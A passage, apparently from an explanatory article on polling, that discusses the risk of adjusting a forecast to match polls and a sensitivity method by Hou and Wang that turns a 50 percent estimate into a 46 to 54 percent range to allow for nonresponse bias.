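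Correcting a forecast to match the polls is risky. Adjusting the Amsterdam team's 2026 House estimate to match the polling average would have replaced an error toward Democrats with a slightly larger one toward Republicans.

Hou and Wang suggest calculating how much the missing people could change the result. If respondents might differ from everyone with the same recorded traits by up to 4 points, the corrected estimate could be off by that much in either direction. The 50 percent in the earlier example would become a range of 46 to 54 percent, before allowing for chance error.
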